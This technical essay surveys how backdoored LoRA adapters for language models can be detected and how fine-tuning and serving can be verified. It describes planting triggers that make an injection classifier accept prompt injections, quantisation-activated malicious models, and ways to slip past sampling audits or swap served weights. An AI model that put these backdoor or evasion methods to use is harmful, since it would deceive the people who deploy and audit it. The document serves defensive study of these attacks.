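Two drifts can have the same norm and rank but different singular values. Suppose one has singular values 7 and 1 and the other has 5 and 5. Both have rank 2 and a norm of √50, or about 7.1, so no bound on norm or rank separates them. But the largest singular value makes up 88% of the sum in the first drift and 50% in the second. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect poisoned adapters to look more like the first, because a backdoor is a simple rule that links a trigger to a response and can dominate the update.

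Sometimes the strongest direction even reveals the planted response. For the Llama adapters, the researchers ranked word fragments by how much this direction raised their likelihood, then recorded the position of the first one related to "HACK" in the top 20, or 21 if none appeared. The average position was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned and 9.59 at 3%. At 1% it was 20.35, so the response usually couldn't be identified.

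*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses such directions to monitor a model while it runs. The method takes the top singular vectors of the drift and flags inputs that produce unusual internal activity along them. It stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks in tests, with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. That rate is per input, not per model, so an insurer with 100,000 harmless queries could still get up to 1,200 false alarms.

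An earlier version of the detector paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B with a simpler method that first adds the four drift matrices together. In that model, the query and key matrices have different shapes, so they can't be added. The paper's worked example is also impossible. It gives a largest singular value of 8.5, which is 0.92 of the sum of all the singular values, so that sum is about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can't exceed this sum, but the paper gives it as 12.3. The later version avoids the shape mismatch by treating each matrix separately.

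Both versions concentrate on layer 21. A combined score for how well clean and poisoned adapters separate was 0.79 at layer 21, 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9. Most of the score's components come from the model's internal activity rather than the weights, so the score doesn't directly measure the detector's accuracy. But the differences between layers suggest that a perfect result at layer 21 may not carry over to a backdoor elsewhere in the model.

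### What else differs between the two groups?

A classifier can separate poisoned adapters from clean ones without detecting the poison if the two groups also differ in some other way. The clean adapters in the calibration set came from eight datasets, including general instructions, school mathematics and programming problems. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't say which datasets or training settings they used for the poisoned adapters. If most of the poisoned adapters came from a single dataset, the classifier may partly have learned to detect that dataset. This is a serious possibility because an adapter's weights can reveal a good deal about its training data.

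In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) reduced this risk by drawing random subsets of the same dataset for both groups. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters covering seven base models, five datasets and five ways of training adapters. The poisoned adapters had triggers in 5% of their training examples. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure or a biblical style.

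PEFTGuard uses the full weight change rather than a few statistics summarising the drift. It multiplies the adapter's two factors together, stacks the resulting matrices for every layer, and feeds them to a neural network trained to tell clean adapters from poisoned ones. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers per adapter. Multiplying the factors also produces matrices of the same shape whatever the adapter's rank.

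| Adapters tested | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, eleven combinations of dataset and trigger | 98.3% to 100% | 0.984 to 1.000 |
| Llama-2-7B, five ways of training the adapter | 98.0% to 100% | 1.000 |
| Seven base models, one poisoned instruction dataset | 98.3% to 100% | 1.000 |

MNTD, an older detector that examines a model's responses to a set of learned queries, reached 88% accuracy on a sentiment task and 51% on an instruction-following task. PEFTGuard reached about 99% and 100% on the same tasks.

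These results are strong evidence that poisoning leaves a trace in the weights. The insurer can't infer from them whether a norm bound could detect it, since a neural network with a billion inputs can use many features besides size. In the main tests, the network also trained on the same kind of poisoned adapters it later had to recognise, often with the same trigger sentence. Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard also works on unfamiliar attacks, training methods and ranks without retraining.

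### Adding a few poisoned examples to the same data

A closely matched comparison comes from Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The adapters classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a model. Every adapter in the main comparison learned from the same 546 examples with the same settings. For the poisoned ones, Lelle copied a few injection prompts, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each and labelled them harmless. (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.)

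On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 25 such copies were enough for a rank-16 adapter to accept every test-set injection prompt that began with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as a clean adapter's.

Lelle computed the norm of the drift in each of the 196 matrices that the adapter modifies and divided it by the square root of the number of entries, so that matrices of different sizes were comparable. The standard deviation of these norms separated the two groups perfectly on this model, but failed on the two others:

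| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of norms | AUC, average norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The perfect score on the 1.5B model is unlikely to be luck. If poisoning had no effect, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest of the 34 scores only once in 46,376 times, and Lelle tried just 19 statistics. The Llama result is much weaker evidence. With three adapters in each group, any given statistic has a 10% chance of separating them perfectly in either direction, so searching through 19 statistics could easily produce one or two perfect separations by chance.

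Even on the 1.5B model, the gap between clean and poisoned scores was narrow. The clean scores ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and the lowest of the 30 poisoned scores was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, about 1% above the highest clean score. That gap is about a third of the range of the clean scores, although Lelle describes it as about ten times the spread among clean adapters.

On the 7B model, the random seed affected an adapter's score more than poisoning did. The seed sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Every adapter with seed 42 scored higher than every adapter with seed 1, whether clean or poisoned. Poisoning shifted the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean scores on the 1.5B model, but by a quarter of one on the 7B model. The best of the 19 statistics had an AUC of 0.697 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging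 a clean one.

The spread of norms can also be high when the backdoor doesn't work. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5B model with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, and the trigger worked no better on them than on a clean adapter. All three still scored higher than every clean adapter, and the ones with 5 and 10 examples scored higher than adapters with 15, in which the backdoor had begun to work. An insurer might be glad to catch a failed attack, but the poisoned examples are also mislabelled, and Lelle didn't test whether a few innocent labelling mistakes would raise the score in the same way.

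### Why the studies disagree about the norm

Lelle found norms more informative than spectral shape on the 1.5B model, where measures of how much one singular value dominates had AUCs close to 0.5. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. The difference probably comes partly from the clean adapters in each study. Lelle trained all the clean adapters on the same examples for the same number of steps, so even a small change in the norm stood out. The other study's clean adapters came from eight datasets, and the norm depends heavily on the data and the length of training. That variation could easily hide the effect of a small amount of poisoned data.

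Poisoning has only a small effect on the norm. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, it increased the average norm by 1.9% to 2.9% in the feedforward matrices and by 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices. An insurer that set its norm bound 20% above the result of a trial run, to allow for honest variation, would not notice a difference of 3%.

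The size of the change doesn't reliably show where the backdoor operates, either. Lelle ran a poisoned 1.5B adapter on prompts containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the backdoor worked on 73% of these prompts. Replacing the outputs of the gate matrices, which had grown most in the poisoned adapters, lowered this to 10% at best. Replacing those of the down matrices, which had grown less, lowered it to 3%.

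### Changing the rank

A threshold that works at one rank can fail completely at another. Lelle trained further 1.5B adapters at ranks 8 and 32, three clean and three poisoned at each. The spread of norms again separated the groups perfectly within each rank:

| Rank | Clean scores (× 10⁻⁵) | Poisoned scores (× 10⁻⁵) | Attack success with 25 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75 to 8.13 | 8.29 to 8.55 | 52.8% |
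| 16 | 10.24 to 10.52 | 10.62 to 11.19 | 100% |
| 32 | 12.55 to 12.81 | 13.04 to 13.43 | 100% |

A threshold of 10.52, taken from the clean rank-16 adapters, misses every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean one at rank 32. An insurer can read the rank from the adapter's settings file, but it would need clean adapters of that rank to set a new threshold.

The scores also depend on whether they include the adapter's scale factor, which is alpha divided by the rank. Lelle apparently kept alpha at 16, so the factor was 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. The published scores seem to omit it, since Lelle defines the update as BA. Including it would double the scores at rank 8 and halve those at rank 32. The rank-16 threshold would then flag every adapter at rank 8 and none at rank 32, which reverses the errors.

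The last column might suggest that a strict rank bound protects against backdoors. At rank 8, the trigger worked only about half the time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 96%. But Lelle tried only 25 poisoned examples at that rank, and an attacker could use more. (The 100% at rank 16 appears to come from a single adapter. In the repeated runs, which stopped at 24 examples, the average was 93.9%.)

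The number of examples an attacker needs also depends on the base model. With 15 poisoned examples at rank 16, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on the 7B model and 31% of the time on the 1.5B model. A rank limit that weakens an attack on one model may therefore have little effect on another, and even a rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly harmful.

### How many false alarms?

A perfect result on 50 clean adapters doesn't show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none among n clean adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 adapters, this falls to 5% at p = 5.8%, so the data are compatible with any rate up to about that level at 95% confidence. For other numbers of adapters, the limits are:

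| Clean adapters tested without a false alarm | Highest compatible rate | Alarms among 100,000 clean adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 53,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, and its detector catches all 100 but has a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. The detector would raise about 5,900 alarms, of which fewer than 2% would be correct. Similarly, if an insurer checking one adapter thinks there is a 1% chance that the service poisoned it, an alarm from this detector raises that chance to only about 15%.

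In the earlier version of the Puertolas Merenciano paper, the detector flagged one of 50 clean adapters, and the paper reported "under 2% false positives". One in 50 is exactly 2%, and the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.1%. The false positive rate is even less certain for Lelle's thresholds, because Lelle set each one at the highest score among four clean adapters and had no others to test it on. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than those four and being flagged.

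All these figures assume that the adapters the insurer checks resemble the clean ones in the study. An adapter trained on insurance conversations may have unusual norms or singular values even if it is clean. The insurer could get a better comparison by training several clean adapters on the same conversations with different seeds, although setting a reliable threshold would require dozens.

These tests mostly assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard withstood five ways of perturbing an adapter's weights, but nobody has established how well such detectors work when an attacker trains the adapter to evade them.

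### Following up an alarm

An insurer that gets an alarm can examine the model's behaviour before rejecting it. Lelle put 21 prefixes in front of known injection prompts and measured how often each prefix made the adapter call the prompts harmless. One prefix that works far better than the rest suggests a backdoor. On the 1.5B model, this test caught all 30 poisoned adapters when the prefixes included any RFC reference, and 25 when they didn't. The same threshold correctly classified the few 7B and Llama adapters tested.

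The method depends on guessing something close to the trigger. When Lelle used a longer trigger made mostly of ordinary words, and none of the prefixes resembled it, the test could no longer tell poisoned adapters from a clean one. The gap between the best prefix and the average was 0.029 for the clean adapter and 0.019 to 0.031 for three poisoned ones.

If the service keeps its weights secret, the insurer can't run a weight-based detector itself. A statistic such as the spread of norms would be easy to add to a certificate, since an exact norm proof already commits the service to the squared norm of each block. The service could then prove that the spread is below a threshold without revealing the norms. Proving PEFTGuard's output would take far more work, because the proof would have to cover a neural network's computation on more than a billion numbers.

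## Proving how a model was trained and which model is served

A closeness certificate describes one set of weights. The service could have produced those weights by training on conversations that the insurer never supplied, and ruling that out requires evidence about the training run. The service could also answer the insurer's customers with different weights, so verification requires evidence about the running model too.

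### Proving every training step

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first posted as *zkLoRA*, lets a service prove in zero knowledge that it carried out LoRA training correctly. The service commits to the base weights and the adapter's starting values. For each training step, it then proves that it ran the model on an example, computed the gradient (which shows how to change each adapter weight to reduce the error), and updated the adapter weights accordingly.

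The service uses sum-checks to prove that the matrix products are correct. For functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, it proves that their inputs and outputs match entries in public tables.

Liao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one A100 graphics processor. Proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Making the commitments, which were 136 to 233 MB in size, took another 156 to 554 seconds. The paper doesn't give proof sizes separately.

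Suppose the service trains once on each of the insurer's 3,000 conversations, one at a time. Proving the run would take about four days for the smallest model and nearly nine for the slowest. Liao and colleagues report a slowdown of about three orders of magnitude, but their figures for the smallest model give a factor of 137, since proving a step takes 122 seconds and running it takes 0.89. Checking the proof of that step takes 1.87 seconds, about twice as long as running it. An insurer that could see the weights would therefore finish sooner by repeating the training than by checking the proof.

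The proof also depends on the formula it encodes being correct. A transformer layer adds its feedforward output f(o) to its input o, so the derivative of the result is 1 + f′(o). The gradient formula in the paper leaves out the 1. If f′(o) is 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 instead of 1.1. If the released code follows that formula, a service that trained with ordinary software couldn't produce a valid proof.

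*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* covers more of the training run. The service also commits to the dataset and to a manifest that lists the training settings. It proves that every batch comes from that dataset and that every update follows AdamW, a common training rule that uses running averages of past gradients. It then merges the step proofs into one. With 2,048-token examples, the paper reports that proving a step takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The final proof is 4.1 MB and takes 181 milliseconds to check.

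These figures are hard to judge because the paper doesn't name its base model. At the stated batch size of 64, its method would prove each example over 400 times faster than VeriLoRA does on a model with three billion weights. The paper also counts 10,000 steps in one pass through the data, but its larger training set of 200,000 examples makes only 3,125 batches of 64.

Its tolerance for rounding is a more serious problem. The proof accepts an update if each weight is within a set distance of the correct value, and the default settings make that distance at least 0.003. At a typical learning rate of 0.0002, AdamW moves a weight by about 0.0002 per step. Read literally, the rule lets a dishonest service move every adapter weight fifteen times as far as honest training would, in any direction, at every step. A norm bound on the finished weights would limit the total change, so a closeness certificate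 is useful even alongside a training proof.

### Repeating a sample of the steps

An auditor who is allowed to see the service's weights and data can rerun part of the training. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the service saves its complete training state every few steps and commits to a record of each step. After the run ends and the records are fixed, the auditor picks steps at random, restores the nearest earlier state and repeats the computation. The results must match to the last bit, which avoids the tolerance problem but requires the auditor to use the same type of hardware and software as the service.

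In one test, a service trained an adapter for a seven-billion-weight model for 100 steps and falsified the record of step 35, reporting that the weights hadn't moved. The auditor's sample included that step, and replaying it exposed the false report. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Making the training exactly repeatable slowed it by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the examples.

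Sampling works poorly against a service that cheats rarely. Ten random picks from 200 steps include a single bad step 5% of the time, and at least one of five bad steps 23% of the time. (Replaying the steps that lead up to each pick can raise these chances.) Xia and colleagues therefore favour steps with unusual changes in the loss or unusually large or small weight updates. In runs of 200 steps, the most unusual 15% included 9 of 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate but only 1 of 15 in which the service skipped the update. A service that planted a backdoor in one step with a weight update of ordinary size could easily escape this kind of sampling.

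### Planting a phrase in the data

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes vTune, an earlier method that needs neither the weights nor a proof. The customer copies a few training examples and adds a trigger phrase to the end of each copied prompt and an unlikely "signature" phrase to the start of each answer. After training, the customer sends about ten prompts with the trigger and counts how often the signature appears. A model that was not trained on the planted examples has almost no chance of producing it.

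When planted examples made up about 0.5% of the data, most models learned the signature well. Two models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service produced it every time. The reported p-values are around 10⁻⁴⁰, but they depend on an estimate of the probability of the signature that is easiest to guess.

The test shows that the service used some of the data, but not that it used all of it. All the planted examples share one trigger and one signature, and in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, five examples were enough to teach a model to link the two, even in a dataset of 1,000. If a customer plants 50 examples among 10,000, a service that trains on a random fifth of the data has about a 98% chance of including at least five, so it could probably skip the other four-fifths and still pass. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument that a random subset would rarely include enough planted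 examples to pass.

vTune also puts a real, if harmless, backdoor into an honest model. A weight-based detector might therefore flag an adapter because of the customer's own test.

| Method | What it checks | Largest model with a stated size | Time or effort to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | every step, on data the service chooses | 13 billion weights | 1.9 to 3.7 s per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | every step, on committed data | none stated | 0.18 s per run |
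| ReplayAudit | sampled steps | 7 billion weights in the full audit | 145 s in one 100-step test |
| vTune | whether the model learned a planted phrase | 13 billion weights | about ten queries |

*zkLLMPoT* proves only the finished model's score, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but the proof doesn't show how the service reached that score.

### A correct run on poisoned data

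A valid training proof doesn't rule out poisoning. Suppose the service adds 25 conversations of its own, each containing a trigger phrase and an approved claim, to the insurer's 3,000. If it then trains by the agreed rule, its proof will still be valid.

VeriLoRA can't detect the extra conversations. Its protocol samples a batch at each step but attaches no proof to the sampling, and the training data stays secret. Xia and colleagues tested a version of their own system without the link between each step and its batch, and that version accepted batches from outside the agreed dataset. When they removed the link to the agreed base model, a service could swap the base model too.

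The insurer can close this gap by making the dataset commitment itself. It builds a hash tree over its conversations and writes the root into the contract. The service must then show that every training example is in the tree, which it can do without revealing which example it used. The 25 extra conversations are not in the tree, so the service can't use them.

The commitment doesn't help if the data is already poisoned. This could happen if the insurer collected conversations from a public website or let the service write some of them. Xia and colleagues explicitly don't try to stop attacks that use harmful data the parties committed to in advance.

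*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds quotas, such as a limit on medical examples per pass, and proves that the service respected them. But the quotas rely on labels attached to the examples, so a poisoned conversation labelled "general" counts as general. A service that draws its batches in secret can also influence the result without adding data. The random choices depend on a hidden starting number, and unless somebody else supplies it, the service can try many and keep the run it likes best.

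### How far could bad data move the weights?

An insurer that suspects that some of its training data is bad may want to know how much damage a few such examples can do. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) compute a region that must contain the final weights whatever an attacker does with a limited share of the data, then bound the model's worst behaviour over that region.

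For example, suppose a model has a single weight w that learns the average of labels between 0 and 1, and each step moves w a tenth of the way towards the average of ten labels. An attacker who controls one of the ten can shift their average by at most 0.1, which shifts w by at most 0.01. If the clean and poisoned runs are already d apart, the next step closes a tenth of that gap and the attacker adds at most 0.01. The new gap is at most 0.9d + 0.01, so it never exceeds 0.1.

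Tracking every weight this precisely isn't feasible, so the method uses looser bounds that are quicker to compute. A simple version keeps an interval for each weight and treats the w in the gradient and the w that the step updates as if they could vary separately. In the example, the bound on the gap then grows from d to 1.1d + 0.01 at each step. It reaches about 11.6 after 50 steps, although the true gap can't exceed 0.1.

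Sosnin and colleagues obtained guarantees for energy-consumption, medical-imaging and self-driving models, all far smaller than current language models. If the method worked at a larger scale, the insurer could base its norm bound on how much poisoned training data it wanted to tolerate. At present, the bounds would probably become too loose to be useful long before a language model finished training.

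### Which weights answer the query?

Even if the certificate is valid and the insurer trusts the training data, a service that hosts the model can send ordinary claims to the certified weights and claims containing a trigger phrase to another model. The certificate remains true because it concerns weights that the service does hold.

If the insurer runs the model itself, it can hash the file as it loads and compare the result with the hash in the certificate. Hashing takes little time. In tests by Xia and colleagues, hashing the full training state, including the adapter, after every step added at most 0.74% to the training time. If the service runs the model, it can sign a statement naming the hash. The signature shows who made the statement, which helps in a later dispute, but doesn't show that the statement is true.

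The hash and the certificate must also refer to the same weights. A Pedersen or polynomial commitment is a different string from the hash of a model file, so a service could certify one set of weights and publish the hash of another without the mismatch showing. The simplest remedy is to use one hash tree for both.

Trusted hardware can provide the missing evidence. The chip measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the operator can't extract. If that software hashes the weights before answering queries, the insurer can check both the program and the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* found that running its training front end inside such hardware added 3% to 6% to the total time. The model's internal values mostly stayed outside the protected area, so the figure doesn't show how much time protecting a whole served model would add. The insurer also has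 to trust the chip's manufacturer.

An inference proof removes the need for that trust by showing that the committed weights produced a particular answer. Solberg's *Sable* needs about a minute and a half for this at 32 billion weights, so proving every answer would take a lot of computing time. Liao and colleagues also mention a separate system, confusingly named ZKLoRA, which proves that a service applied a private adapter correctly when running a model.

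The insurer could save money by waiting until it has received the answers, then demanding proofs for a random 1% of them. This would soon expose a service that always used the wrong model. But if the service switched models for only 50 claims, the insurer would have about a 39% chance of testing at least one of them. The proof must also cover the exact text the insurer sent. Otherwise, the service could add hidden instructions to the prompt and still use the certified weights.

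### Rounding after certification

Services often quantise a model before running it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the weights, so their hash and their drift from the base model change too.

Suppose a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has weights of typical size 0.02, and a four-bit format stores them on a grid with steps of 0.008. Rounding moves each weight by up to 0.004, and the combined change has a norm of about 9.5. Even without any fine-tuning, that is about three times the bound of 3.0 in the GPT-2 policy.

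Quantising the base model in the same way doesn't restore the original drift either. Suppose fine-tuning moved every weight by 0.0002, giving a drift with norm 0.8. After both models are rounded, about 97.5% of their weights match, but the other 2.5% differ by a full quantisation step. The drift's norm is now about 5.2, and it has almost certainly lost any low-rank structure. An insurer therefore needs separate bounds for the quantised model.

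A dishonest service can exploit these jumps. On a grid of whole numbers, a base weight of 0.45 rounds to 0. If the service moves the weight to 0.51, a drift of only 0.06, it rounds to 1.

Egashira and colleagues use this effect to attack a whole language model. They train a malicious version and quantise it. For each weight, they work out the range of full-precision values that round to the same stored number. They then train the full-precision model to behave well again while keeping every weight within its range, so quantising it still gives the malicious version.

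A service could prove that it rounded correctly by showing that each certified weight equals a stored whole number times the grid step, plus a remainder of at most half a step. VeriLoRA already uses lookups to prove the same relation for values inside the model. The proof would connect the quantised model to the certificate, but it wouldn't stop this attack, which uses correct rounding. The insurer should therefore run its behavioural tests on the quantised model too.
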